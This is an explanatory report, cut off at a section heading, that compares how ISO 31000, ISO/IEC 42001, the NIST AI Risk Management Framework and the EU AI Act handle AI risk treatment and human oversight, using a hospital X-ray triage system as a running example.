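# Risk mitigation and human oversight in AI laws and risk management standards

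## Risk decisions, safeguards and the legal force of a standard

AI risk management means finding out how an artificial intelligence system could cause harm and deciding what to do about it. Legislatures, regulators and standards bodies (organisations, mostly private, that publish agreed technical documents for others to adopt) have all written rules for it. These rules share much of their vocabulary, which comes from product safety and business management, but their requirements differ. Some require an organisation to decide what it will do about each risk and record the decision, but leave the choice to the organisation. Others require a particular safeguard, whatever the organisation would have decided for itself. The best-known such safeguard for AI is human oversight, meaning arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct or stop a system in use. An organisation can meet either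 kind of rule without meeting the other. For example, a company that has documented a decision on every risk still breaks a rule requiring a stop button if its system lacks one.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The usual definitions of harm, hazard and risk come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards. ISO and IEC are worldwide federations of national standards bodies. Harm is injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

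Suppose a hospital uses software to sort chest X-rays so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. The hazard is that the software can put an urgent scan at the bottom of the queue. The harm is to a patient whose collapsed lung goes untreated overnight, and its severity is high because the patient may die. The probability depends on how many patients' scans the software sorts, how often it misranks an urgent one, and whether a nurse would notice the patient getting worse in the meantime.

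The hospital's risk response is what it decides to do about this. The equivalent term is "risk treatment" in ISO standards and "risk management measures" in the EU's AI Act. The hospital could keep emergency patients' scans out of the software, add an alarm for any scan that has waited four hours, or warn staff that the software does badly on images from portable machines. ISO/IEC rank such measures, with safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last, because a safe design tends to stay effective, whereas people get round protective devices and ignore instructions. Human supervision is not part of a system's inherently safe design, so under this ranking it should not replace a design change that the developer could reasonably have made.

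The risk that always remains after safeguards are in place is called residual risk. In the hospital, it includes the risk that the software misranks an outpatient's scan on a night when nobody answers the alarm. ISO/IEC call a product safe when its residual risk is tolerable, meaning that people accept it in a given context under the current values of society. They treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. To apply this idea consistently, an organisation needs risk acceptability criteria, which are the tests it sets in advance for deciding whether it may leave a residual risk as it is.

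ISO and IEC tell drafters of standards to decide who sets those tests. The committee can assess the known hazards itself and write its conclusions into the standard, or it can leave the assessment to the manufacturer. Rules for AI also differ in who makes this assessment.

They also broaden the definition of harm to include outcomes such as an unfair job rejection, which worries lawmakers even though it causes no physical injury or property damage. The European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS (2026), therefore refers to risk to people's "rights and freedoms" in its checklist on human intervention in automated decisions. The severity of such a harm is harder to grade than that of a broken arm.

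### A recorded decision, a safeguard or a result

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies regulation by whether it intervenes when an organisation plans, when it acts, or when its activity produces an output that affects other people. For AI, this means requiring a documented risk response, a particular control or a particular result, respectively.

A planning rule might read: "The developer shall record each risk it has identified, what it has decided to do about it, and why." The developer of the X-ray software could comply by adding the alarm, or by recording that it considered the alarm and judged the risk acceptable without one. A mandated control removes that choice, whatever the developer thinks of the risk: "The system shall include a control with which a radiologist can switch off the sorting at any time." A required result sets the outcome but lets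 the developer choose how to achieve it: "The system shall rank at least 99 of every 100 urgent scans as urgent."

Food safety shows how a planning rule works in practice. American meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which seldom detects microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to analyse their own hazards. As Coglianese and Lazer describe the scheme, each firm charts its process, identifies the points at which it can control a hazard, sets a limit for each point, checks the limits on a schedule it chooses, and writes down what it will do when a reading exceeds one. The firm needs no approval before it starts. However, inspectors may read the plan and the records and take samples, and a firm breaks the rule if its plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food. The firm is therefore free to make its own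 plan but must still achieve a required result. Planning rules for AI differ a good deal in whether they are backed by a comparable requirement.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning rules work best where regulated firms differ greatly and the regulator has trouble measuring outputs. Both conditions hold for much of AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, build on this to argue that fixed requirements suit AI badly. A ban on using race as a variable, for instance, would not stop a model from learning to discriminate by postcode. They cite studies from other fields that link planning duties to improvements, including lower toxic emissions in US states with pollution-planning laws and less foodborne illness after the food safety rules. These studies are respectable evidence that planning duties can work, but they come from fields where the emissions or illnesses could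 be counted, and the harms of AI often can't be. Coglianese and Crum also warn that good results are never guaranteed.

Incentives are also a problem, because the firm knows its system best but pays for the safeguards, while other people bear much of the harm. Coglianese and Lazer start from this tendency of private firms to underproduce social goods, and they concede that "good management" is an ambiguous requirement. Requiring a specific control avoids the ambiguity but may force an unsuitable safeguard on some systems. Requiring a result also avoids it, but only where a fair test exists. Coglianese and Crum think it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted car brake to the ordinary test for brakes, but they see far less prospect of a test for a general-purpose model with countless uses.

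Laws can combine these approaches. The AI Act requires a continuous risk management process for high-risk AI systems, the categories subject to its main safety duties. It also bans some practices and, as Coglianese and Crum point out, sets a standard for the statistical properties of training data.

### Forms of human oversight

A hospital may choose human oversight as a response to risk, or a lawmaker may require it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the safeguard that every regime relies on. It usually takes one of three forms.

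In "human in the loop" oversight, a person approves each output before it takes effect. In "human on the loop" oversight, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. In a third arrangement, a person reviews the results afterwards, often in aggregate. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the approver to a gate and the monitor to a switch. If the person does nothing, an output that needs approval is blocked, while one that takes effect unless vetoed within, say, thirty seconds goes through. Later review cannot change decisions that have already taken effect, only future ones. If the organisation holds its decisions back until the review is over, Baum and Laux count this as delayed monitoring, because the reviewer can still intervene in time.

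In another form of human oversight, people set limits before the system runs. For example, nobody can veto a car's emergency braking as it happens, but someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, each form of oversight has a drawback. Approval gives the strongest control but is slow, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring keeps the system fast but depends on vigilance, which declines over time. Later review can handle any volume but finds harm to individuals late. The book recommends layering the three according to the stakes, with individual approval kept for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. All three are harder to apply to software agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Approving every action becomes impossible, a monitor needs a signal that distinguishes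 bad actions from merely unusual ones, and a reviewer needs a log of what the agent did. The EDPS likewise wants oversight in proportion to risk, with formal and fail-safe procedures where the risk to people is high and lighter ones elsewhere, all clearly defined and properly documented.

Sources differ on what "human in the loop" means. An EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, defined it as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle. A veto would satisfy that definition, but Baum and Laux would classify a veto as "human on the loop". It is safer to rely on what a rule requires the person to be able to do than on the label.

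Baum and Laux go further and argue that approving outputs is not oversight at all. In their view, someone who must click "approve" before anything happens is part of the process, while an overseer stands outside it, prepared and able to step in. They contrast two EU provisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so its wording might not cover a decision that a person approves without thinking. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. Ordinary usage of "oversight" is broader. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the human in the loop as a common approach to oversight, and the term has that broader sense below. But Baum and Laux's point that an overseer must be prepared to step in applies to every form of oversight. In 2018 a self-driving car struck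 and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Coglianese and Crum recount that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, and that the human driver, who was "on the loop" to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on a phone. Even an attentive person may give way to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

### Degrees of legal force

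How much an instrument demands is one matter, and what happens to an organisation that ignores it is another.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its scope | Public authorities and courts; sometimes an outside body before sale |
| Harmonised standard | Nobody directly, but following it brings a legal advantage | Whoever assesses the product against the statute |
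| Supervisory guidance | Usually nobody in strict law, though the supervisor expects attention to it | The supervisor's own examiners |
| Certifiable standard | Organisations that seek the certificate or promise compliance by contract | An outside auditor |
| Voluntary framework | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | The organisation itself |

The AI Act is a statute in this sense, although its rules for high-risk systems start to apply only in December 2027 and August 2028. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Deployers, the organisations that use the system under their own authority, have lighter duties. Before marketing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the legal requirements. The provider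 does this itself or, in some cases, hands it to an outside body.

Harmonised standards make that check easier. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as translations of legal requirements into technical specifications, which the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Providers may show compliance in other ways, but those that follow the standards gain a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that they meet the requirements the standards cover. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that the presumption arises only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. No other document has the same effect. The Commission presents its code of practice for general-purpose models as a comparable tool, but the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes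 that the code brings no such presumption. In October 2026, most of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems were still in development.

An international standard has no legal force of its own. ISO (2019) tells its drafters that ISO standards are voluntary, that law takes precedence, and that a standard may not even contain an instruction to obey the law. For example, ISO's model standard on rice, published as a guide for drafters, once required pesticide residues to stay within the limits of the destination country. ISO replaced this required result with a requirement to have a procedure for identifying the limits. ISO also prefers clear documentation requirements where a standard touches on legal duties, because auditors can check documents but cannot realistically verify that an organisation is aware of every law that applies to it.

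The verb in a provision of a standard determines whether it is obligatory. According to Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), "shall" marks a requirement from which the user may not deviate, and "should" marks a recommendation. ISO reserves "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as laws. A "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only those who claim to follow the standard. The verb also does not indicate how much protection a rule gives. "The organisation shall record its decision" is as strict as "the system shall have a stop button", but only the second gives someone a way to stop the system.

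Voluntary standards and frameworks can still have legal effect. A customer can write a standard into a contract. A legislature can create a safe harbour, a provision that protects an organisation from liability if it followed a named standard or framework. Miesner and Mattiuzzo warn that even content a committee did not intend as a requirement may count against a company in a dispute, because a judge may decide that the company knew of it and should have followed it.

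The comparison starts with the ISO standards and the framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which give organisations a general method for managing AI risk without prescribing the outcome. The EU AI Act and its technical standards come next because the Act imposes separate duties to manage risk and to provide for human oversight. The comparison ends with US federal rules for agencies and banks, and laws that rely on a company's own risk plan, so it ranges from binding safeguards to decisions that companies make themselves.

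## The ISO standards: choosing and recording risk treatment

Three ISO documents deal with managing AI risk. ISO 31000, last revised in 2018, gives guidelines for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds guidance on AI. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a management system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how a product must perform. It is the only one of the three that contains requirements, so it is the only one an auditor can certify an organisation against.

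ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) reprints its text unchanged as a national standard. Clause 6 covers planning, clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans, and two annexes give possible controls and advice on putting them in place. A "control" is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a written policy or a stop button.

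### Assessing and treating a risk

Before it assesses anything, the organisation sets an AI policy, objectives, and criteria that distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum for these criteria. A hospital that introduces the X-ray sorting software could accept one dangerously delayed scan a year, or ten, or none. As *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) observes, the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from context, contract or law.

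Clause 6.1.2 covers risk assessment. The hospital identifies the risk that the software will put an urgent scan at the bottom of the queue. It assesses the potential consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates a realistic likelihood where it can, and assigns a level of risk. It compares that level with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. Repeated assessments must be able to produce consistent and comparable results. Otherwise a department could rerun an assessment to get a lower rating.

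Under clause 6.1.3, on risk treatment, the hospital selects its treatment options and determines which controls they need. It compares these with the 38 reference controls in Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one, and adds its own if the list lacks any it needs. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists and justifies its choice of controls, and a treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the residual risks.

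Clause 6.1.4 also requires an impact assessment. The hospital must determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, given the technical and social setting in which the system runs. It must consider the results in its risk assessment.

| Step | Clauses | Records the organisation must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6.1.2, 8.2 | Information about the process; the results of every assessment |
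| Risk treatment | 6.1.3, 8.3 | Information about the process; the Statement of Applicability; the necessary controls; the results of every treatment |
| Impact assessment | 6.1.4, 8.4 | The results of every assessment |

The organisation must repeat both kinds of assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. Clause 8.3 also requires it to implement the treatment plan and verify that the plan works. If the hospital's plan includes an alarm for any scan that has waited four hours, the hospital must install the alarm, and it must revise the plan if the alarm is ineffective because nobody answers it. But the clause requires the hospital to implement only the treatments it chose, so it does not require an alarm if the managers accepted the risk without one.

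### Treatment options, including retaining the risk

ISO/IEC 42001 requires "appropriate" treatment options without listing any. The usual list is in ISO 31000, reproduced in BSI's *BS ISO 31000* (2018), and an organisation may combine the options. The hospital could avoid the risk by not using the software. It could remove a source of the risk, such as by keeping images from portable machines out of the queue if the software reads them badly. It could change the likelihood of a misranked scan by having the supplier retrain the model, or change the consequences by having a nurse check on every waiting patient each hour. It could share the risk through insurance or a contract with the supplier, or retain it "by informed decision". It could also take or increase a risk to pursue an opportunity, such as by extending the software to a second site because faster reading helps most patients. ISO/IEC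 23894 offers the same kind of choice for AI, according to a paraphrase in *Risk Treatment Option* by The Art of Service, a compliance vendor.

ISO 31000 does not rank these options, whereas ISO/IEC's guide on safety puts safe design first and warnings last. Under ISO 31000, the organisation balances an option's benefits for its objectives against the cost, effort and disadvantages. It should not decide on economic grounds alone, but should also consider its obligations, its voluntary commitments and the views of stakeholders.

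In an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the small company StackAware explains how it treated the risks of using OpenAI's products under ISO/IEC 42001. It made a leak of sensitive information less likely by telling staff to opt out, wherever possible, of letting outside companies train models on their data. It relied on OpenAI's promise of indemnity to transfer some of the risk of copyright litigation. And it accepted a remaining risk, which it judged marginal, that OpenAI might act on its own in a way StackAware could not prevent. The indemnity affects who pays if a copyright holder sues but does not make copying less likely, so the copyright holder's risk is much the same as before.

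To retain a risk rather than ignore it, an organisation has to know about the risk, compare it with its criteria and record the outcome. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a designated manager must also approve accepting any risk that remains. ISO 31000 recommends monitoring the remaining risk and treating it further where appropriate. These steps have some value because a manager who must approve a risk may think harder about it, and an investigator can later see who knew about the risk.

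ISO 31000 still leaves organisations wide freedom. After evaluating a risk, an organisation may decide to "do nothing further". If no treatment is available or treatment does not reduce the risk enough, the guidelines recommend recording the risk and keeping it under review. They also recommend further treatment for as long as the remaining risk is unacceptable, but the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptability and does not need the agreement of the patients whose scans are in the queue.

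ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 31000 and had closed comments on a committee draft by March 2026. The 2018 edition applies until the new one replaces it.

### The Statement of Applicability

Outsiders can see an organisation's choices most easily in its Statement of Applicability. The statement lists all the controls the organisation considers necessary, whether or not they come from Annex A. Clause 6.1.3 requires reasons for both including and excluding controls, though guides often mention only the exclusions. Part of the hospital's statement might read as follows.

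| Control | Decision | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A.7.6 Data preparation | Excluded | The hospital buys the model ready-trained and prepares no data for it. The risk assessment identified no risk that this control would reduce. |
| A.6.2.8 Recording of event logs | Included | Staff need the logs to find out why the software ranked an urgent scan too low. |
| Hospital's own control: radiologist can switch off sorting | Included | Treats the risk of a delayed urgent scan. Annex A has no equivalent. |

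The last row is there because this hospital decided it needed an off switch. Another hospital with the same software could rely on the four-hour alarm, leave the row out, and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001.

Clause 6.1.3 gives two examples of grounds for excluding a control: that the risk assessment does not show a need for it, and that no law or other applicable external requirement makes it mandatory. A statute that requires a stop button affects the statement because the hospital could no longer use the second ground, but the obligation comes from the statute and the statement only records it.

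The organisation also has some control over who sees its choices. It must make the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", so it could refuse a patient, a journalist or even a customer.

### The organisation's objectives and other people's interests

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the effect can be good or bad and the objectives are the organisation's own. On this definition, the death of a patient whose scan waited overnight matters because it damages one of the hospital's objectives, such as patient safety, a good reputation or a balanced budget. This causes little trouble in a hospital, because patient safety is already among its objectives. But a company that screens job applications for employers may have no objective that concerns the people it rejects.

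*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) contrasts ISO's focus on broad organisational objectives with the AI Act's focus on harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. It proposes using "consequence" for the direct outcome of a risk for objectives and "impact" for what follows for individuals, groups, society and the environment. An unfair rejection, for example, may have a large impact on the applicant and almost no consequence for the screening company. This difference in focus is one reason European bodies did not simply adopt the ISO standards for the AI Act. Their draft risk management standard, excerpted in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, is expressly not for "managing risk faced by organizations".

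ISO/IEC 42001 is less tied to the organisation's interests than ISO 31000. It shortens the definition of risk to "effect of uncertainty", and a note allows an organisation to use a definition from its own sector, or others such as the harm-based one in ISO/IEC's safety guide. But clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to identify the risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". The organisation therefore helps decide what counts as a risk as well as what to do about it.

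The impact assessment is a serious counterweight to this, because clause 6.1.4 requires the screening company, whatever its objectives, to work out and document what its system could do to applicants. The guidance in Annex B recommends considering people's legal position and life opportunities, their physical and psychological well-being, and human rights, with attention to groups such as children, elderly people and workers. Clause 6.1.4 does not limit the assessment to systems with high potential impact, although *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes it that way. However, the guidance recommends that each organisation specify when an assessment is needed, and some may use this to exempt minor systems.

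ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on how to assess the impact of an individual system. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out that an organisation cannot be certified to it.

The main weakness of the impact assessment is that no finding, however bad, automatically obliges the organisation to change or withdraw the system. The organisation must "consider" the results in its risk assessment, but it decides for itself whether to show them to anyone outside. The screening company could document that its software disadvantages older applicants, have a manager accept the residual risk, and still have followed clause 6.1.4. It would be breaking the law if age discrimination is illegal where it operates. Its AI policy must also include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, but this adds little where the law does not prohibit such discrimination.

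### Human oversight in Annexes A and B

None of the 38 controls in Annex A mentions human oversight, though some are related to it. A.4.6 covers documenting the people involved in a system and their competences, and A.9.2 and A.9.3 cover documenting processes and objectives for responsible use. A.9.4 requires the organisation to use a system in line with its intended use and documentation, so if the supplier's instructions specify a human reviewer, the organisation would have to provide one. But an organisation can exclude any of these controls if it justifies doing so.

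Human oversight appears by name only in the guidance in Annex B, mostly in passing:

- B.3.2 includes it among the areas that can require defined roles.
- B.4.6 includes oversight roles among the human resources that a system may need.
- B.5.3 suggests documenting, as part of an impact assessment, the oversight capabilities, processes and tools available to avoid negative impacts.
- B.6.1.3 recommends that developers consider oversight requirements, especially when a system can affect people.
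- B.8.2 suggests telling users about the need for oversight, and how and when to override the system.
- B.9.4 notes that deployment can require resources to make sure that oversight takes place as required.

The fullest passage, B.9.3 on responsible use, recommends that an organisation determine at which stages to include "meaningful human oversight objectives". This can mean having reviewers check the system's outputs, with authority to override its decisions, or monitoring its accuracy and reporting concerns. It can also mean considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate. Overseers should be trained and understand the system's instructions and their own duties.

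A hospital that followed this sensible advice would have a fair start on an oversight scheme. But the advice does not cover automation bias or recommend measuring how often reviewers catch errors. The closest provision is B.6.2.4, which suggests evaluating whether people who make decisions from a system's outputs can interpret them adequately.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, human oversight is a possible risk response, not a mandated control. The label "normative" on Annex B can mislead, because ISO and IEC normally use that word for material that forms part of the requirements, yet nearly all the annex's recommendations use "should". Clause 6.1.3 requires an organisation to consider the guidance when it implements controls, but Clause B.1 does not require it to document or justify in the Statement of Applicability which parts it followed. The hospital must therefore consider the advice on giving reviewers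 authority to override the software, but it need not explain in the statement a decision to reject that advice.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, is in preparation. It became a draft international standard in November 2025, and the German standards body held a public enquiry on it until 16 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers human control and monitoring of AI systems in all types of organisation, and extends an earlier technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200. As its title indicates, it is guidance, so it would not oblige the hospital to install an off switch, but it may contain much better advice for the hospital than the short passages in Annex B.

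### What a certificate attests

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without being certified. If it wants a certificate, it hires a certification body, an outside company that audits management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in July 2025, sets requirements for these bodies on top of the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Its contents list includes conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, and how to calculate the time an audit needs. The list also includes the initial audit, later surveillance, re-certification, and the suspension or withdrawal of a certificate. Accreditation bodies, which check the certification bodies, can use the document as their criteria.

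At the hospital, an auditor could ask for the risk criteria, the latest assessments, the Statement of Applicability and the manager's acceptance of the residual risks. The auditor could also ask for evidence that the four-hour alarm in the hospital's plan exists and that someone verified its effectiveness. The hospital should not pass the audit if the alarm doesn't exist, however good the plan is.

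ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate, so the auditor cannot use it to judge whether the software ranks scans well enough. The auditor can check that the hospital set and applied its own criteria for evaluating the system, but the standard provides no basis for calling those criteria too lax. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that a certificate attests to a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, and not to the safety, lawfulness or fairness of any particular system. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) says that an organisation can comply with ISO standards while deploying a system that is biased, unsafe or uncontrollable. That paper promotes its own scheme for authorising individual systems, but its point follows from the text of ISO/IEC 42001.

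*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a different approach, the technical assessment of a single system, using a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire. An assessor goes through the system step by step, gathers evidence about its technical properties, and uses that evidence to argue that the system is trustworthy. The paper warns that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act, although a legislature elsewhere can make conformity with the standard a legal defence.

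The certificate also covers only what the organisation put in the scope of its management system. Clause 4.3 lets the organisation set that scope, provided it considers its circumstances and the relevant requirements of interested parties. A customer who sees a supplier's certificate therefore still needs to find out whether the product they want is within the scope, and which controls the supplier left out.

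### Whether a management system changes conduct

Whether a certified process improves conduct is a separate empirical question. The improvements in pollution and food safety that Coglianese and Crum cite followed legal planning requirements, so they are at best indirect evidence about voluntary certification and are not evidence about AI.

There is some reason to expect an effect, because an organisation that must verify its treatments, and expects an auditor to ask for the results, has a motive to find out if nobody answers the four-hour alarm. But a management system is unlikely to reduce harms it was not set up to address. If the screening company sets objectives and risk criteria only for hiring speed, it can carry out every step properly and still treat applicants no better than before.

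Improvement also depends on managers learning what went wrong. A factory owner usually hears about it when a worker loses a finger in a machine, but when a hiring system wrongly ranks an applicant last, the applicant and the company that runs the system may never know. The monitoring and audits that ISO/IEC 42001 requires may therefore find little evidence of such harms.

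## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* is the best-known American document on AI risk. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it contains no requirements that an auditor can check. It lists outcomes for organisations to aim at, such as having a way to switch off a system that goes wrong, and they may use as much or as little of it as they like. NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, wrote the framework under a 2020 Act of Congress. It held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts before releasing the framework in January 2023.

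NIST borrows from ISO 31000 but defines risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, not by the effect on an organisation's objectives. It counts harm to individuals, communities and the planet as well as to the organisation. The death of a patient whose scan waited overnight therefore counts as a harm whatever the hospital's objectives are.

### Four functions and 72 outcomes

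NIST divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities, training and culture, and applies across the other three. Map means working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and how. Measure means testing and monitoring the system. Manage means prioritizing the risks, responding to them and preparing for incidents.

Under Govern, the hospital's board would decide who is accountable for the X-ray sorting software. Under Map, staff would identify the danger that an urgent scan waits overnight. Under Measure, they would test how often the software misranks urgent scans, and under Manage, they would decide whether to add the four-hour alarm.

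The functions break down into 72 outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories. Each is worded as a state of affairs, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" (MAP 1.5), rather than as an instruction that the organisation "shall" or "should" do something. The *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists them, says that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that some organisations may select only some outcomes. NIST does not expect organisations to explain which outcomes they leave out, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 requires them to justify omitting any reference control in their Statement of Applicability.

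### Outcomes on responding to risk

Under MANAGE 1.1, an organisation decides whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". ISO 31000 lists not using a system as one way to treat a risk, while NIST makes this a separate decision about the whole system, which an organisation can first make after the Map work. MANAGE 2.1 adds a comparison with alternatives that do not use AI, so the hospital might compare the software with paying for a second radiologist at night. This is useful because a hospital that starts assessing risks after buying the software may never ask whether it needed it.

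However, the outcome in MANAGE 1.1 is only that "a determination is made". The wording does not identify who makes it, and a decision to proceed or to stop would satisfy it. For example, a hospital that records its reasons and goes ahead with poor software has achieved the outcome as fully as one that rejects the software.

Under MANAGE 1.3, responses to high-priority risks are "developed, planned, and documented", and the options "can include mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting". These options are a shorter version of ISO's treatment options. The organisation decides which risks have high priority, so it can avoid planning a response to a risk by ranking it low. Accepting a risk also counts as a response, with the same standing as reducing it.

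MANAGE 1.3 does not explicitly call for the response to be carried out. If the hospital's risk treatment plan includes the alarm, ISO/IEC 42001 requires the hospital to install it, whereas a written plan for the alarm would satisfy the wording of MANAGE 1.3. Other outcomes in the framework partly fill this gap. For example, the heading of MANAGE 2 refers to strategies that are implemented as well as planned.

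MANAGE 1.4 covers documenting the residual risks to "both downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". NIST expects this documentation to make providers think through their product's risks and to warn its users. The supplier of the X-ray software could tell the hospital that the software reads images from portable machines poorly, and the hospital could then keep those images out of the queue.

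The patient is neither an acquirer nor an end user. NIST defines end users as those who use a system for specific purposes, here the radiologists, and puts people affected by the system's outputs in a separate group. MANAGE 1.4 does not itself provide for telling patients which risks the hospital has left in place, though other outcomes do cover patients. MAP 5.1 addresses the likely impacts on them, and MANAGE 4.3 includes telling affected communities about incidents and errors.

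NIST also defines residual risk in two ways. Its main text uses ISO's definition, the risk remaining after treatment, while MANAGE 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Suppose the alarm catches nine of every ten dangerously delayed scans. The risk of missing the tenth is residual under the first definition, but a literal reader of the second could say that the hospital has mitigated the risk and has nothing to document. The first definition is therefore safer.

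### Risk tolerance and the advice to stop

Whether a hospital may leave that tenth scan as it is depends on its risk tolerance, which NIST defines as readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve objectives. Organisations apply their tolerance through risk acceptability criteria. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the application, will probably change as systems and norms change, and varies with an organisation's priorities and resources. For example, an error rate that is harmless in software for sorting holiday photographs could kill people in software for sorting X-rays. NIST also says there is no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risk, so a numerical limit would often be hard to check.

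NIST says that organisations should follow any existing legal, sector or professional rules on acceptable risk, and should "define reasonable risk tolerance" for themselves only where there are none. MEASURE 2.6 describes a system whose residual risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". Where there is no outside rule, the organisation sets that tolerance itself, so a hospital that tolerates ten dangerously delayed scans a year, for example, is within its limit if it has nine.

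NIST's reasons explain why it could not choose one limit for every use of AI, but they don't show that the organisation that benefits from a system should choose the limit. A regulator or a professional body could set one for a single use, and NIST itself names communities and policy makers among those who can influence tolerances. It also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where disputes over tolerance remain unresolved.

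NIST goes further in one sentence, saying that an organisation should stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risk, "in a safe manner", until it can adequately control the risks. Its examples are imminent and significant negative impacts, severe harms that are already occurring, and catastrophic risks. These examples give the sentence some substance because they describe facts about the world, not an organisation's appetite for risk. A hospital could not easily cite a high risk tolerance to justify using software if patients were dying because it put their scans at the bottom of the queue.

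NIST does not say who decides that a risk has become unacceptable. Under GOVERN 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, so the decision would normally fall to the hospital's management or, for the product as a whole, to the supplier's. If they decide that the system is fine, or never consider the matter, the framework does not provide for anyone else to step in. It names no authority to notify, sets no deadline and requires no outside review. MEASURE 1.3 includes consulting outside experts and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation that tolerates more risk can consult less.

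The advice to stop is also easy to overlook, since it is in the explanatory part of the framework and not among the 72 outcomes. A patient injured after the hospital ignored it would have to rely on another law, such as negligence. In a negligence case, a court might or might not treat NIST's advice as evidence of what a careful hospital would do.

### Outcomes on human oversight

Human oversight appears by name only in the guidance of ISO/IEC 42001, whereas NIST includes it among the outcomes themselves.

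| Outcome | What it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3.2 | Policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for people who work with AI systems and oversee them | Which roles there are and what authority they carry |
| MAP 3.5 | Oversight processes that are "defined, assessed, and documented" in line with the organisation's policies | Whether anyone reviews individual outputs |
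| MANAGE 2.4 | Means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use", with responsibilities assigned | Who can stop the system, and how quickly |

MAP 3.5 relies on policies that the organisation writes under the Govern function, such as those in GOVERN 3.2, so under both outcomes the organisation decides what oversight involves. If the hospital's policy is that a manager looks at monthly statistics, the hospital can define, assess and document that process without any radiologist ever checking a ranking. The most valuable word in MAP 3.5 is "assessed", because it implies that somebody finds out whether the oversight works, but NIST sets no test for this.

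MANAGE 2.4 is much closer to a mandated control. Unlike MANAGE 1.3, it does not list accepting the risk as an option. It describes an outcome in which a means of stopping the system is "in place and applied". A hospital with no way to turn the software off has not achieved that outcome, but it may decide not to pursue it at all.

The wording would also cover a button on the radiologist's desk and, arguably, a contract under which the supplier disables the software on the next working day. That contract would be little help to a patient who arrives overnight with a collapsed lung. The reference to intended use causes another difficulty. If the designers gave too little weight to signs of illness in children, software that works exactly as they intended may be consistent with its intended use and still be dangerous.

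### How the Playbook expands an outcome

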